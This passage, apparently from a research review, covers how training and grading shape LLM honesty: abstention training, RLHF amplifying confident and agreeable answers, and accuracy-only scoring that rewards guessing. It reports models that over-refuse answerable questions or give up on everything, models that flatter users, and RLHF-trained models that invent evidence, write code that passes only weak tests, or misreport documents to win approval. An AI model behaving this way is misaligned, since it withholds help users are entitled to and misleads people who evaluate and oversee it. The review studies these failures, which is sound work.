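The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, here $(0.75 + 0.90)/2 = 0.825$. A model that never declines and a model that always declines both score 0.5.

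The honesty score can rise even when a model becomes less reliable. If the six unnecessary refusals in the table became wrong answers, over-conservativeness would fall to zero and the honesty score would rise to 0.875. Accuracy would stay at 55%, so it would not reflect the decline either.

The comparison also depends on an older version of the model, which may have known different things. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) avoids this problem by testing the same model twice. After the model declines some questions, the researchers use a new prompt to make it answer them and see how many of its refusals were unnecessary.

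On TriviaQA, the recipe clearly worked better than a prompt that merely allowed the model to decline:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Prompt that allows declining, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Recipe with plain answers | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Recipe with verbal hedges | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
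| Recipe with one example per sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Accuracy here includes responses that apologise and then give the right answer. Even the most prudent model gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions it should have declined. On 1,320 other requests, such as summaries and creative writing, ratings by two AI judges hardly changed (GPT-4's fell from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10 at most), so the training did not make the model noticeably less helpful in general.

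### Transfer to new questions

The models also declined more often outside TriviaQA, but sometimes when they should have answered. On another set of factual questions, the version with one example per sample declined 24.4% of the questions it used to get right, compared with 15.9% on TriviaQA. For the version with verbal hedges, the rate rose only from 10.7% to 13.6%.

Yang and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions that the model could not know the answers to, each asking who wrote a particular scientific paper published in 2023. With the prompt alone, the model declined to answer 28.9% of them. The recipe raised this to only 34.2% with plain answers, but to 79.9% with verbal hedges and 86.2% with one example per sample. On 1,000 easy questions that the model had generated, the versions with the recipe declined to answer between 3.6% and 9.4%.

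These results are encouraging, but every question about papers had the same form, so a model that had learned to decline any question like "Who wrote the paper ...?" would get a perfect score. To rule that out, the test would need to include famous papers, because a model that declines only when it doesn't know the answer would answer those questions.

Zhang and colleagues report even higher refusal rates on unanswerable questions, such as ones about invented concepts. Their models declined 87 to 99% of them, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1 to 35%. These tests contained only unanswerable questions, so the results don't measure how often the models would refuse similar but sensible ones. On answerable questions from new domains, R-Tuning was better than ordinary fine-tuning at ranking right answers above wrong ones in four of six comparisons and worse in two. The evidence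 therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that refusal is a general "meta-skill".

### Labels that go wrong

The recipe requires a threshold, and any threshold misrepresents what the model knows about some questions. Suppose the model gets a question right in 3 of 10 samples. With a threshold of 0.1, it learns to state the answer without hedging, even though it is usually wrong, while a threshold of 0.4 teaches it to say it doesn't know, and the user loses an answer that might have been worth checking. As Yang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 1, the model became more prudent but also more over-conservative. A developer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with a missing one, which depends on whether the model is used for, say, a pub quiz or in a hospital.

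A sharp threshold also gives opposite labels to questions that the model represents similarly. The model might name the right country for one small town once in ten attempts and never for another, so one example demonstrates an answer and the other a refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies these conflicts as one cause of over-refusal, where a model declines questions it could have answered. The other cause is that the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning, so it may become able to answer a question while the target is still a refusal.

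For the same reason, labels made for one model don't suit another, and Yang and colleagues built a separate training set for each base model. The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both unknown questions and harmful requests. The models lost a good deal of general ability and gave fewer correct answers when the safety training came first, but not when it came last.

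Models may also learn to decline in response to an instruction rather than a lack of knowledge. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, which means the model had not learned to decline on its own. They recommend always including the instruction, which is sensible advice for a product.

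*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found a similar dependence in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers changed only the instructions, keeping each image and question the same, the models declined different questions. Further training raised refusal rates on unanswerable questions to nearly 100%, but some responses declined and then attempted an answer anyway, so a high refusal rate can include responses that still make unsupported claims.

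### Training a model to fall back

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated labels because it scores the current model's own attempts. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the obvious reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value $c$ in between for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". Under this reward, a model with chance $q$ of success should attempt the problem when $q$ is greater than $c$ and fall back otherwise.

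In practice, this reward often taught the model to give up on everything. With $c = 0.4$, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, learned to answer every training problem with "I don't know". The trouble is that the training signal fades as successes become rare. In a simple model with three outcomes, a small increase in the score for success raises its probability $p_S$ at a rate of $p_S(1-p_S)$. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, that rate is only about 0.01. The logarithm of $p_S$, however, rises at a rate of $1-p_S$, or 0.99. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

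$$J = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_E$ is the probability of an error. The first term keeps pushing the model to solve the problem, and the second rewards it for avoiding errors. They prove that the signal no longer fades when the model almost always falls back, but the proof concerns exact probabilities, while real training has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts. In a maze task with $c = 0.8$, training still collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64.

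The new objective also changes what the ideal model does. If a model succeeds in a share $q$ of its attempts and can't tell which ones will fail, a little calculus shows that $J$ is highest when it attempts the problem with probability

$$a = \min\left(1, \frac{1-c}{1-q}\right).$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, the model attempts the problem 22% of the time, and nine in ten of those attempts are wrong. Under the original reward, it would always fall back. The logarithms therefore prevent collapse partly by preserving some guessing, unless the model can recognize a failing attempt while working on it.

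Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with five values of $c$, each paired with a sentence in the prompt that asked for a different degree of caution. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model made errors on 79.1% of attempts when the prompt told it always to answer, and on 8.9% when the prompt told it to be careful and avoid guessing. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the careful prompt. If the model never declined when told always to answer, that is a drop from about 21% to 18%, while the share of its answers that were right rose from about one fifth to about two thirds.

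That improvement is useful, but it might be smaller in ordinary use, because the high error rate came from a prompt that asked for guesses. For the same number of errors, both models also had more successes than versions trained to state their confidence and then decline when it fell below a cutoff.

The evidence that this caution extends beyond mathematics is weaker. AbstentionBench is a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions from fields such as medicine and history. Its F1 score combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. The trained model's average F1 rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the prompts became more cautious, while Qwen's own instruction-following model scored 0.590. But about 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score 0.62 on the pooled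 questions. That figure is not exactly comparable with the averages over datasets, but it suggests that 0.677 is only a modest success. However, the benchmark may underrate the trained model, because it counts a refusal as a mistake when a question is answerable but too difficult for the model.

Rewarding a model for falling back can also help it succeed. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to play Minesweeper, a puzzle game in which a single wrong move loses. Avoiding every mine without finishing the board counted as a fallback. With a fallback reward of $c = 0.5$, the model solved 77.4% of 500 new puzzles and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% without the reward. The researchers suspect that safe moves left the model with boards that were easier to finish.

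In mathematics, the trained models often explained in their reasoning why they were giving up, for instance because they couldn't recall a theorem or had found a contradiction. But the reward depended only on the final outcome. In one response about counting coins, the model wrote "Upon researching, I find" and gave a rule for when a method fails, though it couldn't look anything up. It ended with "I don't know" and received the full fallback reward despite the invented research.

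## Human ratings that favour confident and agreeable answers

Developers can use answer keys and fact-checkers to score trivia, mathematics and biographies, but not advice about a difficult letter or comments on a poem. For advice and comments like these, they usually reward the model for responses that people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training can turn even a slight preference among raters for confident or agreeable wording into a strong habit in the model.

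### How training amplifies a small bias

Suppose a user asks when a battle took place. One response gives the date flatly, and another gives the same date but adds that the model isn't certain. The evidence for both is the same, yet raters choose the flat one 60% of the time. To turn such choices into a reward, developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It links the chance that raters prefer response A to B to the difference between their scores:

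$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A preference of 60% therefore gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$.

Without a restraint, a model trained on this reward could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, with a weight $\beta$. The probabilities that best balance reward and penalty are

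$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the flat answer by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

| Raters choose the flat answer | Odds of the flat answer multiply by | Share of flat answers, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 58 | 98% |

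The multiplier is the same whether the model knows the date or is guessing, because the raters see the same wording in both cases. Suppose the original model answers flatly 90% of the time when it knows the date and 10% of the time when it is guessing. At the optimum, those figures rise to 99.8% and 87%, so a flat answer goes from being good evidence that the model knows the date to being almost no evidence.

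Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and raters mark down the errors they notice. Increasing the penalty to $\beta = 1$ would also help, since the odds would rise only 1.5-fold, but the model would learn less of what raters rightly prefer.

### Accurate comparisons can distort probabilities too

Even an unbiased judge can make a model poorly calibrated if training treats comparisons as probabilities. For example, a bus might come at either 9:00 or 9:20, with equal probability, and a truthful judge might say which of two predicted times was closer. A prediction of 9:10 beats 9:00 whenever the bus comes at 9:20, and beats 9:20 whenever it comes at 9:00. Every prediction therefore wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same score. A model that fits its own probabilities this way will give 9:10 a one-third chance, even though the bus never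 comes then.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle. A small language model read a description of each push and assigned probabilities to 12 outcomes. The researchers knew the true frequencies because they had run every combination of hidden conditions, such as friction. At first, the model assigned 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred for that push. After training on 64 comparisons per push, it assigned them 39% in one run and 43% in another.

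Collecting more comparisons did not help. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that the best fit to the comparisons would put 37.9% of the probability on such outcomes, and the trained model came close to that figure. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for how the judge chose kept the share below 1%. With the original loss, the model's most likely outcome was still nearly always the right one, so training had damaged its calibration much more than its ranking of outcomes.

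The experiment used one small model, a simulated judge and no penalty for departing from the original model. Developers of chat assistants also don't normally read reward scores as probabilities. The experiment therefore clearly shows that this way of fitting comparisons can ruin calibration, but it doesn't show how much damage it does in ordinary assistants.

### Confidence before and after training on ratings

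OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence from a large model, a pair of calibration plots. On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained model's probabilities for the lettered options had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the error rose to 0.074. The plots cover one model and one kind of question, and they don't separate the effect of ratings from that of the other post-training steps.

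The formula for the optimum suggests a possible cause. If the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the probability that the original model gave an answer, training raises all the probabilities to the same power, greater than one, and so increases the advantage of likely answers over less likely ones. For example, cubing a 60–40 split and rescaling it gives 77–23. Flattening the probabilities by one fixed amount would undo this exactly, which may be why that repair worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues.

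In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters penalise admissions of ignorance, so models learn to make assertions without regard to whether they are true. The essay offers no data, but Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested part of the idea on reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They made two copies of each response and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the response.

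Leng and colleagues also report that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but their figures for Llama 3 8B don't support this. Across six question sets, each answered with and without step-by-step reasoning, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. This is partly because the model often became more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

RLHF harmed calibration when the researchers added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the same reward model. Calibration error was then higher than before RLHF in 9 of the 12 comparisons. A reward model's bias toward high confidence scores seems to matter most when the language model writes such scores during training.

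### Why assistants agree with users

Raters may also reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

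The clearest cases of dishonesty involved poems. Sharma and colleagues first checked that an assistant could name the poet behind each of 15 famous poems, then credited each poem to someone else and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the wrong name without correcting it. All these models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

To find out whether ratings encourage such behaviour, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points,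 but under the formula above even a 56% preference multiplies the odds about 11-fold.

They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably on difficult misconceptions. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably came from not knowing the answer rather than from enjoying the flattery.

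The effect on trained models was mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat users' mistakes about poems. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source.

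A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found less bias in the ratings than this account might suggest. It examined three collections of human comparisons to see whether the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other did. The collections were Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which the earlier study had also used; Chatbot Arena, which holds votes from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, which holds choices by people in five countries.

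| Collection | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right, and agreeing with a true statement isn't sycophantic. Where the user made an invalid claim about morals or other people, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

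Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable responses weak, but training may strengthen it. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the battle example. Those responses may also have been better in other respects. The researchers did not train any models on these data, so it is unknown how much training would amplify the preference.

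The researchers trained models on scores from an AI judge, which many developers now use alongside human raters. Claude Opus wrote the judge's instructions for 20 values, which the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For "social harmony", for example, the judge was instructed to reward responses that avoid corrections even when the user is wrong. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that favoured the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. The average difference in inappropriate agreement between the two copies grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps of training to 3.0 after 1,000. The difference was still growing, but at that point it was modest, especially since the values had been chosen to produce sycophancy.

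In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

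Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's other tests looked good and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI did report that users in a pre-release trial seemed to like the model.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

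Ratings can also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

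| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong responses accepted before | Wrong responses accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The question-answering model had already invented evidence before training, but afterwards it did so more convincingly, for instance by making up statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried.

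When Wen and colleagues trained other models with a reward for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less, which supports the view that the imperfect reward was to blame. The programming results are weaker evidence about human ratings, because the reward there only simulated evaluators by running the two simplest tests. The models were also small, and people with more time might catch more errors.

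The study also does not show that the models knew they were wrong. A probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on these models. A model can learn which arguments win approval without having worked out the right answer, so it may give more misleading answers without lying more often.

It is easier to establish what a model knows when the relevant text is in the prompt. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents whose main claim was false or socially objectionable. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. On safety-related topics, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3% after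 DPO. The share that reversed the document's claim without warning the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that hedged rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Such a summary misreports the document, even if what it says about the world is true. The model was given the document, and the earlier version could usually report it correctly, so this looks more like dishonesty than ignorance. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training comparisons had marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as worse, but the before-and-after comparison cannot prove this explanation.

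### What repairs have achieved

Post-training that includes ratings doesn't always make models less truthful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that, in the tests mentioned earlier, InstructGPT added unsupported information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the version trained only on demonstrations did so even less often, so the ratings may not be the reason for the improvement.

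Different raters and instructions might reduce the bias in the ratings themselves. Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement, which is encouraging, but its prompts and responses also differ from those in the other collections, so the raters may not be the reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance between cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong. They have not yet tested whether either change makes a trained model less sycophantic.

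An easier method is to change the instructions to the reward model. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. The reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses than it did without the request. On the most difficult misconceptions, the reward model without the request chose a sycophantic response from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time.

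For stated confidence, Leng and colleagues tried two repairs that need no answer key. One trains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on responses that raters preferred and to low confidence on those they rejected. The other removes the confidence score from a response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

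$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a response is one point better than average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward. If it is one point worse, stating 90% subtracts 0.8.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
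|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.21 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF with requests for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

Both repairs reduced calibration error without a real loss of accuracy, and scores on tests of general conversation stayed about the same. But AUROC remained close to 0.5, so the stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. The repairs seem mainly to have lowered the model's confidence across the board. The adjusted reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to state 100% for any response likely to score above average and 0% for any other.

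Sycophancy varies so much among recent assistants that it can't be an unavoidable result of current training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 assistants 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, and sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

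## Scoring that rewards guessing

Scoring against an answer key avoids the bias towards confident wording, because a wrong date is marked wrong however confidently the model states it. But most keys give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. They also give a mathematical argument that pretraining produces hallucinations even when the training text contains no errors.

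### Facts that appear only once

The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts, and many appear in the training text only once or not at all.

The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training text helps to estimate how many are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a large sample consists of items that appear only once, the next item has about a 20% chance of being new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Like the model that copied the biographer, it will state dates for them anyway, and nearly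 all will be wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $s = 0.2$ and 100 million examples, the right-hand side is $0.18 - \delta$. With 1,000 examples it is negative, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large collections of text.

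The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. The recognition test uses a mixture of half real statements and half random false ones, and classifies a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice the error rate of this test. For birthdays absent from the training text, no test can do better than a coin toss, so the model's error rate when writing is close to 100%.

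A miscalibrated model can avoid the bound. If it answers "I don't know" to everything, it makes no errors, but that answer appears far more often in its output than in the training text, which makes $\delta$ large. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for calibration. If $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models rather than to finished assistants. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

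Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the bound, since the theorem already allows for such answers. As with the biographer, what the writers didn't know is a poor indication of what the model doesn't know.

The theory depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact was a statement that the training source could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated if it produced any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version allows errors to be defined as falsehoods, but assumes that the training text contains none. Neither version considers what the model believes, so the bound concerns truthfulness, not honesty.

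Facts that appear only once in the training data also can't explain every hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that models often invent books and articles, although real publications tend to be mentioned in many places. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

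### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the model's best guess has a chance $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average even when the question asks for someone's birthday, where $q$ may be 1/365. Web search doesn't change this, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

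Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair response with invented facts.

Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a benchmark can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on it. For instance, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

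The argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing is sound, but counting the benchmarks that grade this way does not show how much of today's guessing they cause. The argument also applies more clearly to abstaining than to hedging. Kalai and colleagues say that right-or-wrong tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty, but that depends on the grader. If the grader accepts "probably 14 March, though I'm not sure", a model can earn the point while honestly expressing its doubt.

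### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target $t$ in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so abstaining is better. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula and the *Nature* version give 3.)

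| Target $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school exams have long used penalties like these, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that every question should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric, and that the main benchmarks should do this instead of separate hallucination tests that developers can ignore. A good model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

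Graders can apply this score without knowing what the model believes. A model that can estimate its own chance of being right does best by acting on that estimate. Its choice shows only whether the estimate is above $t$, whereas a model rewarded for stated probabilities has to give the estimate itself.

The main practical objection to stating penalties in test questions is that users rarely say how bad a mistake would be. A model could learn to abstain when a question includes a penalty and guess the rest of the time, much as some models abstain only when told they may. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use, but reply that the harm from an error varies too much for one hidden penalty to suit every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

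### How often recent models guess

The *Nature* version includes SimpleQA results for four leading models from 2025. The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning any penalty. They then added a consistency check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

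| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Unanswered, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as the years when a nineteenth-century Mexican general was vice president, so these models would make fewer errors on ordinary questions. But three of the four almost always answered, even though two of those three were wrong nearly half the time.

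The check reduced wrong answers by about two thirds for three models and by a third for Claude. But it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty, the check improved every model's score. It also seemed to help slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but for that case the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

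Claude's results suggest that it would have answered most of the questions it skipped incorrectly. When it was instructed to always guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 27% of the questions it had skipped right, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer. Its high rate of abstention also shows that accuracy-based leaderboards don't force every developer to release a model that answers everything.

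Stating the penalty helped, but only partly. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They answered too often even when told the penalty, which suggests that they overestimated their chances of being right.

### Penalties as training rewards

Developers can also use these scores as rewards during training. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a right-or-wrong reward with a ternary one, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

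Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer and worse than a right one, so training can only make it rarer. Under the ternary reward, a group of $n$ responses with $a$ right answers and $w$ wrong ones averages $(a-w)/n$, so abstaining, which scores 0, is above average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This matches the 50% target in the table, where a wrong answer loses 1 point.

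In the experiments, the right-or-wrong reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while the ternary reward preserved a meaningful amount. With the ternary reward, abstention became rarer in groups that also contained a right answer. These results are more direct evidence than the survey of benchmarks because they show the effect of a right-or-wrong score during training.

Harsher penalties for wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. For a typical problem, answering therefore scored higher on average than abstaining as long as $\lambda$ was below $0.701/0.299 \approx 2.34$.

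| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence needed to answer | Problems the model declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1–3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% |

Under the harshest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which an ideal model would still answer. At $\lambda = 2.9$, it was slightly selective, declining 11% of the problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others. For the most part, though, the penalty led the model to answer or decline all problems together, instead of deciding on each one by how likely it was to be right.

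Arora and colleagues' original reward for falling back is the same scheme with different numbers, and it also taught a small model to give up on every question. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Mohamadi and colleagues found that excessive abstention faded under one penalty but became universal under a harsher one. A penalty that is fair for grading a finished model can therefore work badly in training, because the model may stop answering before it learns which answers to trust.

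### When a checker can confirm only one answer

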